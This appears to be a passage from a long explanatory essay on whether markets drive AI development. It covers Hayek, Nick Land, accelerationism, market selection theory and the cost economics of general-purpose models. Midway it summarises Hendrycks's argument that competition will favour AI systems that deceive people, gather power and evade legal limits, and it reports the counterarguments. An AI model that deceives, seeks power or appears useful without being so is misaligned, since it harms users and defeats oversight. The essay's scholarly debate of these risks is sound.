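# Do markets drive the development of intelligent machines?

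## The claim, its origins and its five links

Those who believe that markets drive the development of intelligent machines argue that prices reward whoever solves problems best, that competition for money removes the rest, and that machines able to do almost any kind of work win in the end. On this view, market economies were always going to produce artificial intelligence (AI), whoever happened to build it. Most of the underlying ideas come from economists of the Austrian school, who studied how order arises without a planner. The British philosopher Nick Land turned these ideas into a thesis about AI, and some people who now found and fund AI companies hold a version of it.

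The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "drive" means. Nobody can rerun the last century without markets to see how computing would have developed. Companies build the leading AI systems today, but governments and universities paid for much of the underlying research, so the history supports more than one explanation. "Drive" could mean that markets speed up the development of intelligent machines or that they make it inevitable, and the first can be true without the second.

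Four terms need defining first. *Price discovery* is the process by which buying and selling turn scattered information into a price. If one bidder at a house auction knows about the damp and another knows that a school will open nearby, the final bid reflects both. *Monetary competition* is rivalry in which money gained or lost decides who can go on acting and growing, not rivalry between currencies. For example, a café that cannot cover its rent closes, however good its coffee. *Market selection* is the growth of some traders, firms or products at the expense of others through profit and loss, as when streaming services took customers from video rental shops. A *general-purpose system* is one AI system that handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, such as a chatbot that drafts a complaint letter and then corrects a spreadsheet, unlike a program that only plays chess.

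### Hayek's argument about prices

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that his colleagues had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everything people want, it could work out the best plan by logic alone. It would move goods around until the rate at which one good can substitute for another was the same in every use, because wherever those rates differ, a swap would make someone better off.

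No such mind exists, because knowledge about production is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle this week or which warehouse has a surplus. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows little except temporary opportunities. A central office cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, since its clerks would have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision. So the person on the spot has to decide. But that person cannot see what is happening elsewhere, and the rest of Hayek's argument is about how little of it they need to know.

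Hayek illustrates this with tin. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, its price rises. A manufacturer who uses tin does not need to know which happened, or where, because the higher price is reason enough to use less. Some users switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, and the people who relied on those look for other substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although perhaps only a handful know why. The adjustment spreads without anyone seeing the whole market, because each person's limited view overlaps with somebody else's. Hayek describes the price system as a kind of "machinery for registering change", in which producers watch a few pointers as an engineer watches dials.

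Hayek hedged this more than many of his admirers do. He wrote that the adjustments are probably never perfect, that the mechanism works less well as prices grow rigid, and that people stumbled upon it without understanding it and are still far from making the best use of it. Two other limits matter more for AI. First, the tin story explains how people act on knowledge that somebody already has. It doesn't imply that the people who know most get richer, let alone that they build thinking machines. Second, Hayek allowed, at least for the sake of argument, that with *scientific* knowledge a well-chosen body of experts might be in the best position, and much of what goes into an AI system is knowledge of that sort.

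Hayek came closer to the modern claim in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, where he described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise be unknown, or at least unused. This argument about new knowledge is the part of Hayek's thinking that Land needed. The personal website Neon Vagabond quotes the lecture in an essay on Land's sources.

### Land's thesis

Land taught philosophy at Warwick University and in the 1990s cofounded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk. The group gave rise to accelerationism, whose adherents want to speed capitalism up instead of resisting it. Land later moved to Shanghai and became a founding figure of the "Dark Enlightenment", an online right-wing movement sceptical of liberal democracy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", according to Sobchak's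 *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*.

In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the question in his title had guided him for twenty years. "Teleological" means having to do with ends, and Land holds that capitalism and AI share one end point. He supported this by pointing to a resemblance. Researchers who bolt simple robot parts together and watch for behaviour that nobody programmed talk about emergence and self-organisation, and advocates of deregulated markets have talked in much the same way for decades. Land wondered whether anyone could usefully keep the two apart. This is thin evidence, because people can share a vocabulary just from reading the same books. Land himself named one such book, Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, which joined the two fields by analogy.

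Land supplied a mechanism in *Teleoplexy* (2014), a difficult essay in an Urbanomic anthology. He starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people who consume less now can put the savings into better tools and produce more later, like a fisherman who goes hungry for a week while he makes a net. Competition turns this into a loop, which the philosopher Vincent Lê explains most plainly in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Rival producers must put most of their profits into better means of production or fall behind, and lower costs and higher profits show which improvements were real. People once made tools in order to consume more, but making better tools becomes the purpose of the economy. Land calls this turning of means into ends "teleoplexy" and treats it as indistinguishable from intelligence. He forecasts that prices will channel capital into automation,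 then into machines that copy and improve themselves, and finally into an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines.

Some of this can be tested, and Land wanted it to be. He wrote that accelerationism has to track the development "whether to confirm or disconfirm" the expectation. One can check whether firms that reinvest in machinery outgrow firms that do not, whether the traders and companies that profit most are the ones that solve problems best, and whether investors who expect a profit put their money into automation or somewhere else.

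Other parts of the claim can't be tested. In a 1993 essay quoted by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, Land called the history of capitalism an invasion from the future, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against that. In a 2017 interview he said that capitalism and AI are the same process, a statement that *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022) treats as a key to his philosophy. That is just as hard to test, because if the two are the same by definition, it makes no sense to ask how much capitalism contributes to AI.

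Even the testable parts of the claim are hard to check using prices, for reasons Land himself gives. A price shows only what a thing is worth relative to other things, and the value of money changes. Asset prices also reflect guesses about the future, so a share price may rise sharply because investors expect intelligent machines that never arrive. And because traders are part of the process they are valuing, their estimates change it.

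Land is less certain of the outcome than his reputation suggests. In *Teleoplexy* he thought it probable that states, corporations and research institutions would change the result, and "quite conceivable" that some of them would abort the process, perhaps in the name of a "friendly AI". He went further in the conversation with Lê. When Lê maintained that politics cannot threaten capitalism, Land replied that politics had long seemed to him to be destroying it, and that China had once been superb at preventing it. He argued that capitalism started in northern Italy because the city-states could not agree on what they wanted. A military engineer could always take an invention from one to the next, and any state that rejected it risked giving a rival the advantage. On this account, the thesis depends on a failure of coordination, which people may or may not repeat. A few minutes later Land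 partly retracted this with a comparison to Calvinist predestination, in which the future looks open to the people living through it although God has already settled it.

Investors have a more optimistic version of the claim. In a 2023 manifesto on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen invoked Hayek and called the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Fortune (2023) quoted his line that the "techno-capital machine" never stops spiralling upward, and pointed out that he had skipped over several hundred years of market crashes. Andreessen has a financial interest in the claim, which does not make it wrong, but the manifesto goes well beyond Hayek. It is well supported that people can use prices to coordinate what they know, but the claim that the whole arrangement is an intelligence, and a growing one, needs an argument of its own.

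### The objection from the left

Two writers on the left, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, had by then attacked Land's earlier work in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published by Critical Legal Thinking. They conceded that competition between firms sets technological development going and that capitalism was the most advanced economic system so far. But they argued that Land confuses speed with acceleration. An economy can move very fast within fixed limits, with firms releasing version after version of the same basic product because each one sells. Patent wars and the monopolisation of ideas also let companies profit without competing. Williams and Srnicek concluded that capitalism suppresses technology as much as it unleashes it. They wanted planning instead, and admired Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage an economy with computers, though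 they admitted that it had failed.

Tuomas has a related complaint about Land's use of the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They described capitalism as both loosening old constraints and imposing new ones, but Land focused almost entirely on the loosening. Tuomas grants that Land's picture is not pure fantasy, because automation is real, but sees no reason to assume that the process will reach its supposed end point before the climate crisis disrupts it.

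Williams and Srnicek's claim in the 2013 manifesto that the only thing still developing was marginally better consumer gadgetry now looks wrong. Villarreal (2026), writing from the same side of politics in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, thinks that AI is on track for artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do whatever mental work a person can), whether or not there is a bubble. This does not show that Land was right, because a technology can flourish in a market economy for reasons that have little to do with the market. The complaint about direction also still stands, since a firm that builds impressive machines may build only the ones it can sell.

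### Five links, three strengths

Part of the trouble is that the claim bundles together five steps, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. **Prices reward better problem-solving.** Whoever forecasts demand more accurately or finds a cheaper method earns more. If the money goes to luck instead, or to whoever holds the patent, then success in the market is a poor sign of intelligence.
2. **The rewarded grow.** They reinvest and take over more of the work. Owners may spend the profits, though, and governments may redirect them, which is what Land complains of when he says that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs.
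3. **The reward favours general over narrow ability.** Hayek's shipper and estate agent point the other way, since both live off one small corner of the world. Without this link, markets yield a crowd of clever specialised tools.
4. **It favours machines over people.** Karl Marx argued in his "Fragment on Machines", which Neon Vagabond treats as the crucial text for Land, that firms have strong reasons to move skill out of the worker and into the machinery, until the worker merely watches over it. The step stalls wherever people stay cheaper or customers prefer a person.
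5. **It outweighs other drivers.** Armies, universities, law and plain curiosity shape AI too. If they matter more, the first four links could all be sound and still explain rather little.

A chain like this is weaker than it seems. If each link has a four-in-five chance of holding and the links are independent, all five hold only about a third of the time. The links are probably not independent (an economy that pays good problem-solvers well also makes it easier for them to grow), so the true probability could be higher. It still cannot exceed the probability of the least likely link, and it equals that probability only if the other four links hold whenever that one does.

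People also make the claim at different strengths. Some mean that markets *speed AI up*, so that it would arrive later without them. Others mean that markets *steer* it, so that expected profit decides which machines engineers build. Still others mean that markets make it *inevitable*, a position close to that of the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. One can hold these views separately. Williams and Srnicek accept that markets steer AI but doubt that they speed it up, and someone who accepts both may still think a treaty could halt AI development. Inevitability is the strongest claim because it requires all five links and the premise that people will never manage to refuse AI collectively.

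Economic theory, trading records and experiments mainly provide evidence on whether prices reward problem-solving and whether those rewarded grow. One such experiment is the Hayek machine, an artificial economy of programs that bid for the right to act. What buyers pay for and what laboratories choose to build are better evidence on whether markets favor general over narrow ability, and machines over people. Comparing markets with the other drivers requires evidence on who funded AI, statistics on invention, spending and publication, and cases where people held back a profitable technology.

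## Theory: when do markets reward the better predictor?

Economists call the first two links of the claim the *market selection hypothesis*, the idea that money flows to the people who make better decisions, until they own nearly everything and prices reflect what they think. Economists relied on it for decades before anybody checked it mathematically. It holds in some model economies and fails in others, and AI companies don't work in the kind where it holds most cleanly.

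### Selection without foresight

Economics textbooks described firms as maximising profit, but Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a manager who faces an uncertain future can't know which decision will do that. He proposed looking at firms' results and ignoring the reasoning behind them. Firms that happen to make a profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, however their managers make decisions.

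His example is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Before long, everybody still moving is on that road. An onlooker might praise their foresight, though they had none. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, a different set of travellers gets going again, and nobody has changed course. (Economists have since tried something similar with programs that bid at random.)

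If selection works on people who don't think, then market success is poor evidence of intelligence. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how far luck can go. If two million Parisians paired off and each pair tossed coins, once a second for eight hours a day, until the two players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm may likewise have lasted a century by luck, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how many firms started. A survivor also doesn't have to be good in any absolute sense, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

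Milton Friedman made a bolder version of the argument in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote at length in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). Critics had objected that managers lack the information and tools for the calculations in economic theory. Friedman replied that businesses whose behaviour happens to match profit maximisation will prosper and expand while the rest shrink, so economists can treat the survivors as if they had done the calculations. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to stock markets. Traders who forecast better than average would get richer, their forecasts would have more influence on prices, and prices would become more accurate. Cootner's version is the easiest to test because one can state it mathematically.

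### How money moves to the better forecaster

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the cleanest derivation. Traders bet on an event, such as a candidate winning an election, through a contract that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The contract's price in pounds, *p*, implies a probability for the event, so a price of £0.65 implies a probability of 0.65. Each trader *i* owns a share *wᵢ* of all the money and believes the probability is *pᵢ*.

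Assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule and stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. A person who stakes everything on each favourable bet will eventually lose it all, and a person who always stakes the same small sum never benefits from compounding. A trader whose probability *pᵢ* for the event is above the price *p* stakes (*pᵢ* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of their wealth on it, and a trader whose probability is below the price stakes (*p* − *pᵢ*) / *p* against it.

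Every bet needs somebody on the other side, and this fixes the price. The buyer of a contract puts up *p* and the seller puts up 1 − *p*. Dividing each trader's stake by the cost of one contract gives the number of contracts they want:

buyers: *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*) / *p*(1 − *p*)

sellers: *wᵢ*(*p* − *pᵢ*) / *p*(1 − *p*)

The totals must match. The denominators are the same, so they cancel, and since the wealth shares add up to 1, what remains is

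*p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

The price is the average of everybody's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose two traders, Mira and Tom, have £100 each and bet on whether an event will happen. Mira believes its probability is 0.8 and Tom believes it is 0.5, so the price is 0.65. Mira stakes about £43 on the event and Tom stakes about £23 against it. If the event happens, Mira takes Tom's stake and they end up with £123 and £77, which are shares of 0.615 and 0.385. If it doesn't, Tom takes Mira's stake and they end up with £57 and £143. In general, if a trader believes the probability is *pᵢ* and the price is *p*, the trader's share is multiplied by *pᵢ*/*p* when the event happens and by (1 − *pᵢ*)/(1 − *p*) when it doesn't.

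That is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a statistician thinks the event's chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. After seeing the event happen, the statistician should give the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of 0.615, which equals Mira's share of the money. If Mira and Tom bet again with the same opinions, the new price will be about 0.685, the same as the statistician's new forecast. The price therefore changes as a learner's forecast would, even though neither trader's opinion has changed.

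Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 traders and an event that happened half the time. Each trader held a fixed belief about the event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the frequency of the event so far. Since no trader's belief changed, the price moved only because money passed from worse forecasters to better ones.

They also proved a limit on how much worse the market can predict than any one trader. A forecast's log loss is ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Over any number of rounds, the market's total log loss can exceed trader *i*'s by at most ln(1/*wᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is the trader's starting share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 4.6, roughly the loss from calling seven coin tosses fifty-fifty. The limit holds because a trader's final share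 equals the starting share times *e* to the power of the market's total loss minus the trader's, and no share can exceed 1. It holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

This is a strong result, but it compares the market with the best trader present, not with the truth. Suppose the real chance is 0.7. Mira's wealth relative to Tom's grows by a factor of 1.6 each time the event happens and shrinks to 0.4 of its previous value each time it doesn't. Over ten typical rounds, the event happens seven times and her relative wealth grows by about 70 per cent. In the end Mira owns practically everything and the price settles near 0.8, which is further from the truth than the 0.65 it started at. Selection made the price less accurate by bankrupting Tom, whose error had been offsetting hers.

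Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, showed how a market can avoid this. If traders with opposite biases each give enough weight to the market price, as people do when they suspect it reflects information they lack, then both survive and the price becomes more accurate than either of their private opinions. Many gamblers already do something similar when they stake only part of the Kelly amount out of caution. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as betting the full amount on a mixture of one's own belief and the price. So a market can predict better than its best trader, but only if traders give enough weight to the price and wealth stays spread among them instead of all going to the best predictor.

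### Patience can beat accuracy

Kelly bettors never spend anything. Real people do, and how much they spend turns out to matter as much as how well they predict. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, worked out who survives when traders also choose how much to save. They assumed *complete markets*, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome that pays if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Each trader has a discount factor β, the weight they put on consumption in the next period compared with this one. A trader with a β of 0.95 is less patient than one with 0.98. The trader's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

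log β − Σ *q*(*s*) log [*q*(*s*) / *b*(*s*)]

Here *q*(*s*) is the true probability of outcome *s* and *b*(*s*) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is the *relative entropy* of the truth from the belief, which measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. It is zero when they are exactly right and grows as they get worse. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing.

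If all traders are equally patient, the first term is the same for everyone, so accuracy determines which traders the market rewards. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) had already proved this case, which is the best theoretical support for the market selection hypothesis. Suppose an event happens half the time, but one trader is certain that the chance is 0.6. That trader regards a very long record with half hits and half misses as practically impossible, and will sell claims on such records for next to nothing. An accurate trader buys these claims, which pay off because such records are the ones that occur.

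An accurate trader can lose to a less accurate one who is more patient. For example, suppose the true chance of an event is 0.5. Trader A, who believes it is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.95, loses to Trader B, who believes it is 0.6 but has a discount factor of 0.98.

| | Belief | Discount factor | log β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
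| B | 0.6 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

B has the higher index, so B ends up with almost everything and the price settles at 0.6, even though another trader knew the truth from the start. B didn't need to be extraordinarily thrifty to win, since any discount factor above about 0.97 would have been enough.

A result that favours savers fits Land's account of capitalism in one respect, since his account also starts with people who consume less now in order to produce more later. But saving isn't a form of intelligence, and fairly unintelligent people can survive in an economy that selects for the index if they reinvest.

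The long run in these theorems can also be very long. If A and B both have logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction), B's advantage is only about 1 per cent per period, while chance moves their relative fortunes by about 20 per cent per period. B's accumulated advantage takes about 360 periods to match the typical size of the accumulated random swings. If a period is a year, no firm or fund should expect to last that long. Bigger differences in accuracy would show up much sooner.

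### Bets that nobody can place

This result depends mostly on the assumption of complete markets, which no real economy satisfies. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that the market selection hypothesis can fail without this assumption, even among equally patient traders.

Suppose a trader is far too optimistic about an asset and saves heavily to buy it, which pushes up the price. A trader with accurate beliefs sees that saving is a bad deal at that price and sensibly spends more instead. Because the optimist keeps saving and the realist doesn't, the realist's share of wealth shrinks year after year. The realist has no way to profit from better knowledge because the market is incomplete. In a complete market, the realist could sell the optimist claims on the good outcomes and buy cheap claims on the bad ones.

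*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports Sandroni's finding that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility do well even in incomplete markets. But incomplete markets still matter for AI, because an investor who thinks that one way of training a model will beat another can seldom buy a claim on just that. The closest substitute is a share in a company, whose price also depends on its managers, its lawsuits and stock market sentiment. These other influences can easily make an investor lose money on the share despite being right about the method, and can let a mistaken enthusiast do well for years.

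### Who pays to find things out?

So far we have taken traders' beliefs as given, but gathering information costs money, and this leads to a contradiction in the idea of a price that reflects all information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains the contradiction with a model of one risky asset. Traders can pay a research cost *c* to learn part of the asset's return in advance, and the rest is chance. Those who pay push the price up when they find good news and down when they find bad news. The others save their money and watch the price.

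If the price reveals everything that informed traders know, traders who skip the research do just as well and save its cost, so nobody pays for research. But then the price reveals nothing, and anyone who did a little research could make a large profit. Neither situation can last, so market prices cannot contain all available information when information is costly.

Real markets escape because prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with information. In the model, the supply of the asset varies at random, so an outsider who sees the price rise can't tell whether someone has learned good news or whether the asset is just scarce that day. The informed keep part of their advantage, and people go on buying information until the last one to do so is no better off than the people who didn't. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They also calculated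 its size, for traders with a particular attitude to risk:

1 − *r*² = (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

The left side is the share of the knowable news that the price leaves out (*r* is the correlation between the price and that news), *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the knowable variation in the return divided by the unknowable variation. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the price leaves out about 11 per cent of the knowable news. Doubling the research cost, *c*, raises that to 22 per cent. Adding noise doesn't change the share, because it attracts just enough extra researchers to cancel it out.

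This result gives mixed support to the claim about intelligent machines. Markets pay people to find things out, and a machine that made research cheaper would make prices more informative. But in this equilibrium, informed traders are no better off than uninformed ones after paying for their research, so there's no reason to expect them to dominate the market. The sole owner of such a machine could do very well for a time, as high-frequency trading firms hope to by being faster than everyone else, but if everyone could buy one, it would give nobody a lasting advantage.

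Later models with costly or unequal information also don't show that markets always reward the better predictor. *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) found that how traders' research methods affect their survival depends on the kind of information involved. Blume and Easley cite a study of the Grossman–Stiglitz economy in which uninformed traders never disappear. According to *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014), traders with more money to invest have stronger reasons to pay for information, so they tend to forecast better, and their trades have more influence on the price. Prices may therefore be accurate, and rich traders well informed, even if nobody became rich through superior judgement.

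### From traders to firms and products

AI companies differ from traders in ways that mostly weaken the argument. A trader's winnings automatically back the trader's next forecast. In a firm, the owners decide how much profit to leave in the business, and this can reverse Friedman's conclusion. Blume and Easley describe a model by the economists Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise the expected value of the dividends they will pay. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, so a long enough run of bad luck will ruin it. Firms that keep more cash than their shareholders would like have a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, then, nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profit.

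Friedman is right in some models. In one by Nelson and Winter, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and the profit maximisers grow fastest by reinvesting what they earn. But prices change as firms grow, and this changes which methods are most profitable. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, they found that inefficient firms could sometimes drive out efficient ones.

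An AI model doesn't own the money it earns and can't reinvest it, so markets instead increase or reduce how much it is used. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this is enough for natural selection, which needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already vary. Developers base new versions on old ones, or at least reuse the same designs and data, and customers adopt some systems far more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Despite Microsoft's monopoly, Internet Explorer died out once users found it slow and unsafe, and its successor runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, its former rival.

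Hendrycks thinks the result will be bad. He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that hold back, and that an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". Over many generations, he expects selection to favour systems that deceive people and gather power. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they have intentions.

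In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because breeders chose which dogs would have puppies. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection in the wild. AI systems are closer to livestock than to wild animals, because people choose which ones to build, release and withdraw. Competition between sellers can even make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it.

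Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for killing, as people have bred fighting dogs. They would also share Hendrycks's fears if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision. And they admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't understand its inner workings.

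Boudry and Friederich seem right on the main point. As long as customers do the choosing, the outcome depends on what customers want, and no law of evolution makes them want ruthlessness. But Hendrycks has a good reply when he lists both being useful and merely *appearing* useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. Selective breeding doesn't remove this problem, and Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Passengers notice when planes crash, but someone who buys a legal summary from a chatbot may not notice that it's wrong, since people usually seek such help because they don't know the law well themselves.

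Selection among AI products will therefore produce better problem-solvers only under three conditions. Buyers have to be able to tell good answers from plausible ones, at least eventually. Profits have to go back into whatever earned them. And the firm with the better method has to have some advantage before rivals copy the method, which they often do quickly. If they copy it immediately, the method spreads but its inventor doesn't grow. That still advances the technology, but it isn't the mechanism the second link describes.

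### Accuracy about traded events

Even where the theorems hold, markets reward something narrower than intelligence. The survival index depends on a trader's patience and beliefs, but not on how the trader formed those beliefs. In the simulation with 100 traders, the money went to those who happened to start with a belief close to the correct one. A trader who had reached the same belief through a deep understanding of the event would have earned the same amount.

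The theorems also don't require a winner to know about many things. Under the Kelly formula, a trader who agrees with the market price bets nothing, and so loses nothing. An expert on tin can therefore stay out of every other market and still get rich on tin, much as Hayek's shipper earns his living by filling half-empty steamers. A trader who could beat the price in a thousand markets would grow rich faster, so a general ability pays if it gives an edge in each of them. But an ability that is second best everywhere earns nothing from such bets, even if it does well on tests.

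## Theory: why would buyers pay for general and autonomous machines?

The third link of the claim, that markets favour general over narrow ability, seems to contradict one of the oldest ideas in economics. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) argued that workers can specialise more in larger markets. In the remote Scottish Highlands, a nail-maker could not sell enough nails to live on, and each farmer was butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. In a city, somebody could make nails all day and buy bread. AI companies sell to the whole world, so by Smith's reasoning they should be selling thousands of narrow machines.

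But a specialised maker can produce something general. In 1951 the economist George Stigler called such trades "general specialties", and *Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) took up the phrase. A railway company, for example, only runs trains, but it runs them for mines, farms and cotton mills. So Smith's principle allows for general machines, provided that somebody can make a living building them.

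### Many uses or heavy use

*The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (Bresnahan and Gambardella, 1998) explains when a general tool has the advantage over specialized ones. It splits the size of a market into the number of different uses for a technology and the average size of each use. A general tool does each job a little worse than a tool made for that job, but its maker can spread the cost of development over every use. The general tool therefore has the advantage when there are many different uses, but not when a few uses are each large enough to cover the cost of developing a specialized tool.

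Gambardella's *Innovation Inside and Outside the Company* (BBVA OpenMind) gives two examples. Japanese firms built compact general-purpose machine tools for small manufacturers in many industries, while American toolmakers mostly built dedicated machines for one huge customer, the car industry. In software the roles were reversed. America had millions of personal computers with varied owners in the 1980s, so its software firms sold standard packages. Japan had fewer personal computers and relied on mainframes, whose large owners paid for custom programs. The pattern of demand can explain both cases, while national habits can't.

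Some statistical evidence also supports the theory. Arora and colleagues (2009), whose results Gambardella reports, studied firms that design chemical plants for other companies. The number of these firms rose when a market gained buyers, but not when existing buyers got bigger. Conti and colleagues studied American laser makers between 1993 and 2001, when some states passed a regulation that made finished goods more expensive to produce. This gave laser makers a reason to sell lasers to other firms instead. As the theory predicts, the makers that responded by developing more general lasers tended to be those that had no factories for finished goods and whose customers were spread evenly over many markets.

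Lasers are very different from AI, and "general" has two meanings here. Economists call a technology general if many industries use it, so an electric motor counts even though it only turns a shaft. A general-purpose AI system has to do many kinds of thing. Under this theory, a company has a reason to build one only if the jobs have enough in common for a single system to learn them all. In the nineteenth century, gun-makers and bicycle-makers could share suppliers because both needed metal bored, drilled and ground. Whether legal drafting and chemistry overlap in the same way is a technical question, and demand alone can't make them overlap.

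### The break-even point

An invented example shows how the two numbers interact. Suppose a specialist AI system costs $2 million to build for each task. A general system costs $1 billion, once, and can do all the tasks, but it's bigger and costs two cents more each time somebody uses it. With *u* uses per task, the general system is cheaper overall if the number of tasks exceeds

$1,000,000,000 / ($2,000,000 − $0.02 × *u*)

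The bottom line is what the general system saves on each task: the price of a specialist minus the extra running costs.

| Uses per task | Extra running cost per task | Saving per task | General system wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20,000 | $1,980,000 | 505 tasks |
| 10 million | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | 556 tasks |
| 50 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 tasks |
| 100 million | $2,000,000 | nothing | never |

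At 100 million uses per task, the extra cents eat up the whole saving, and adding more tasks doesn't help.

The two cents can also represent the general system's lower quality. If it makes one more mistake in every thousand uses and a mistake costs $20, that comes to two cents a use. If a mistake costs $2,000, it comes to $2 a use, and the narrow system is the better buy for any task with more than a million uses. Narrow systems should therefore last longest where errors are expensive. But a general system may do a job better because of what it learned elsewhere, as when knowledge of the world helps a machine translate an ambiguous sentence. In that case the narrow system doesn't catch up at any volume.

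### How foundation models fit

AI companies' costs look a lot like this. A *foundation model* is a large AI model that a company trains once on a vast amount of data and then adapts to particular jobs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of such a model into a large fixed sum for the initial training, a much smaller fixed sum for each area of application, and a low cost for each use. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the *compute*, or computing power, used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The same model can then check code, edit prose and plan holidays. The invented example left out the cost of adapting the model. Adding $100,000 per task for this would raise the break-even point at 10 million uses only slightly, from 556 tasks to 588.

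Lower running costs help the general system most on heavily used tasks, where it was weakest. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in the eighteen months after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. If running costs fell at that rate for both general and specialist systems, the two-cent gap between them would shrink to 0.16 cents. At 100 million uses per task, the general system would then be cheaper overall above about 543 tasks, whereas before it was never cheaper.

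Training costs, by contrast, have risen. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for the leading systems roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. Tripling the billion dollars in the example triples every break-even point, so a general system needs more uses to recover its cost, and a market of a given size has room for fewer companies that build one. The industry figures include more recent prices and spending.

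The arithmetic compares total costs, but a developer still has to recover the billion spent on training. In 2024 the leading models were so similar that, by many accounts, competition had pushed prices down to roughly what it cost to run them. At such prices, no developer earns back the cost of training. Grossman and Stiglitz found a similar paradox in markets for information, where nobody pays for research if prices reveal the results. Companies that kept investing presumably expected larger markets later, or fewer rivals.

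They also had to guess what people would use the models for. Bresnahan has since pointed out that the usefulness of a reusable invention is obvious only afterwards, and that the incentive to invent depends on how much the inventor knew at the start. Hyperion Catalysis, one of Gambardella's cases, developed a new family of carbon materials and at first struggled to find uses for them. It eventually sold more than forty products in four industries, but no investor could have known that number beforehand. AI companies have had a partial remedy in *scaling laws*, regularities that predict how much a model will improve with more compute. These make the engineering less risky, but they don't predict who will buy the result.

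### Why let the machine act?

A general model could still be something that people only consult. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky proposed in the early 2010s that advanced AI should work this way, as a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes but doesn't drive the car. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers would prefer *autonomous systems*, which act on their own over many steps, because such systems are worth more and learn better.

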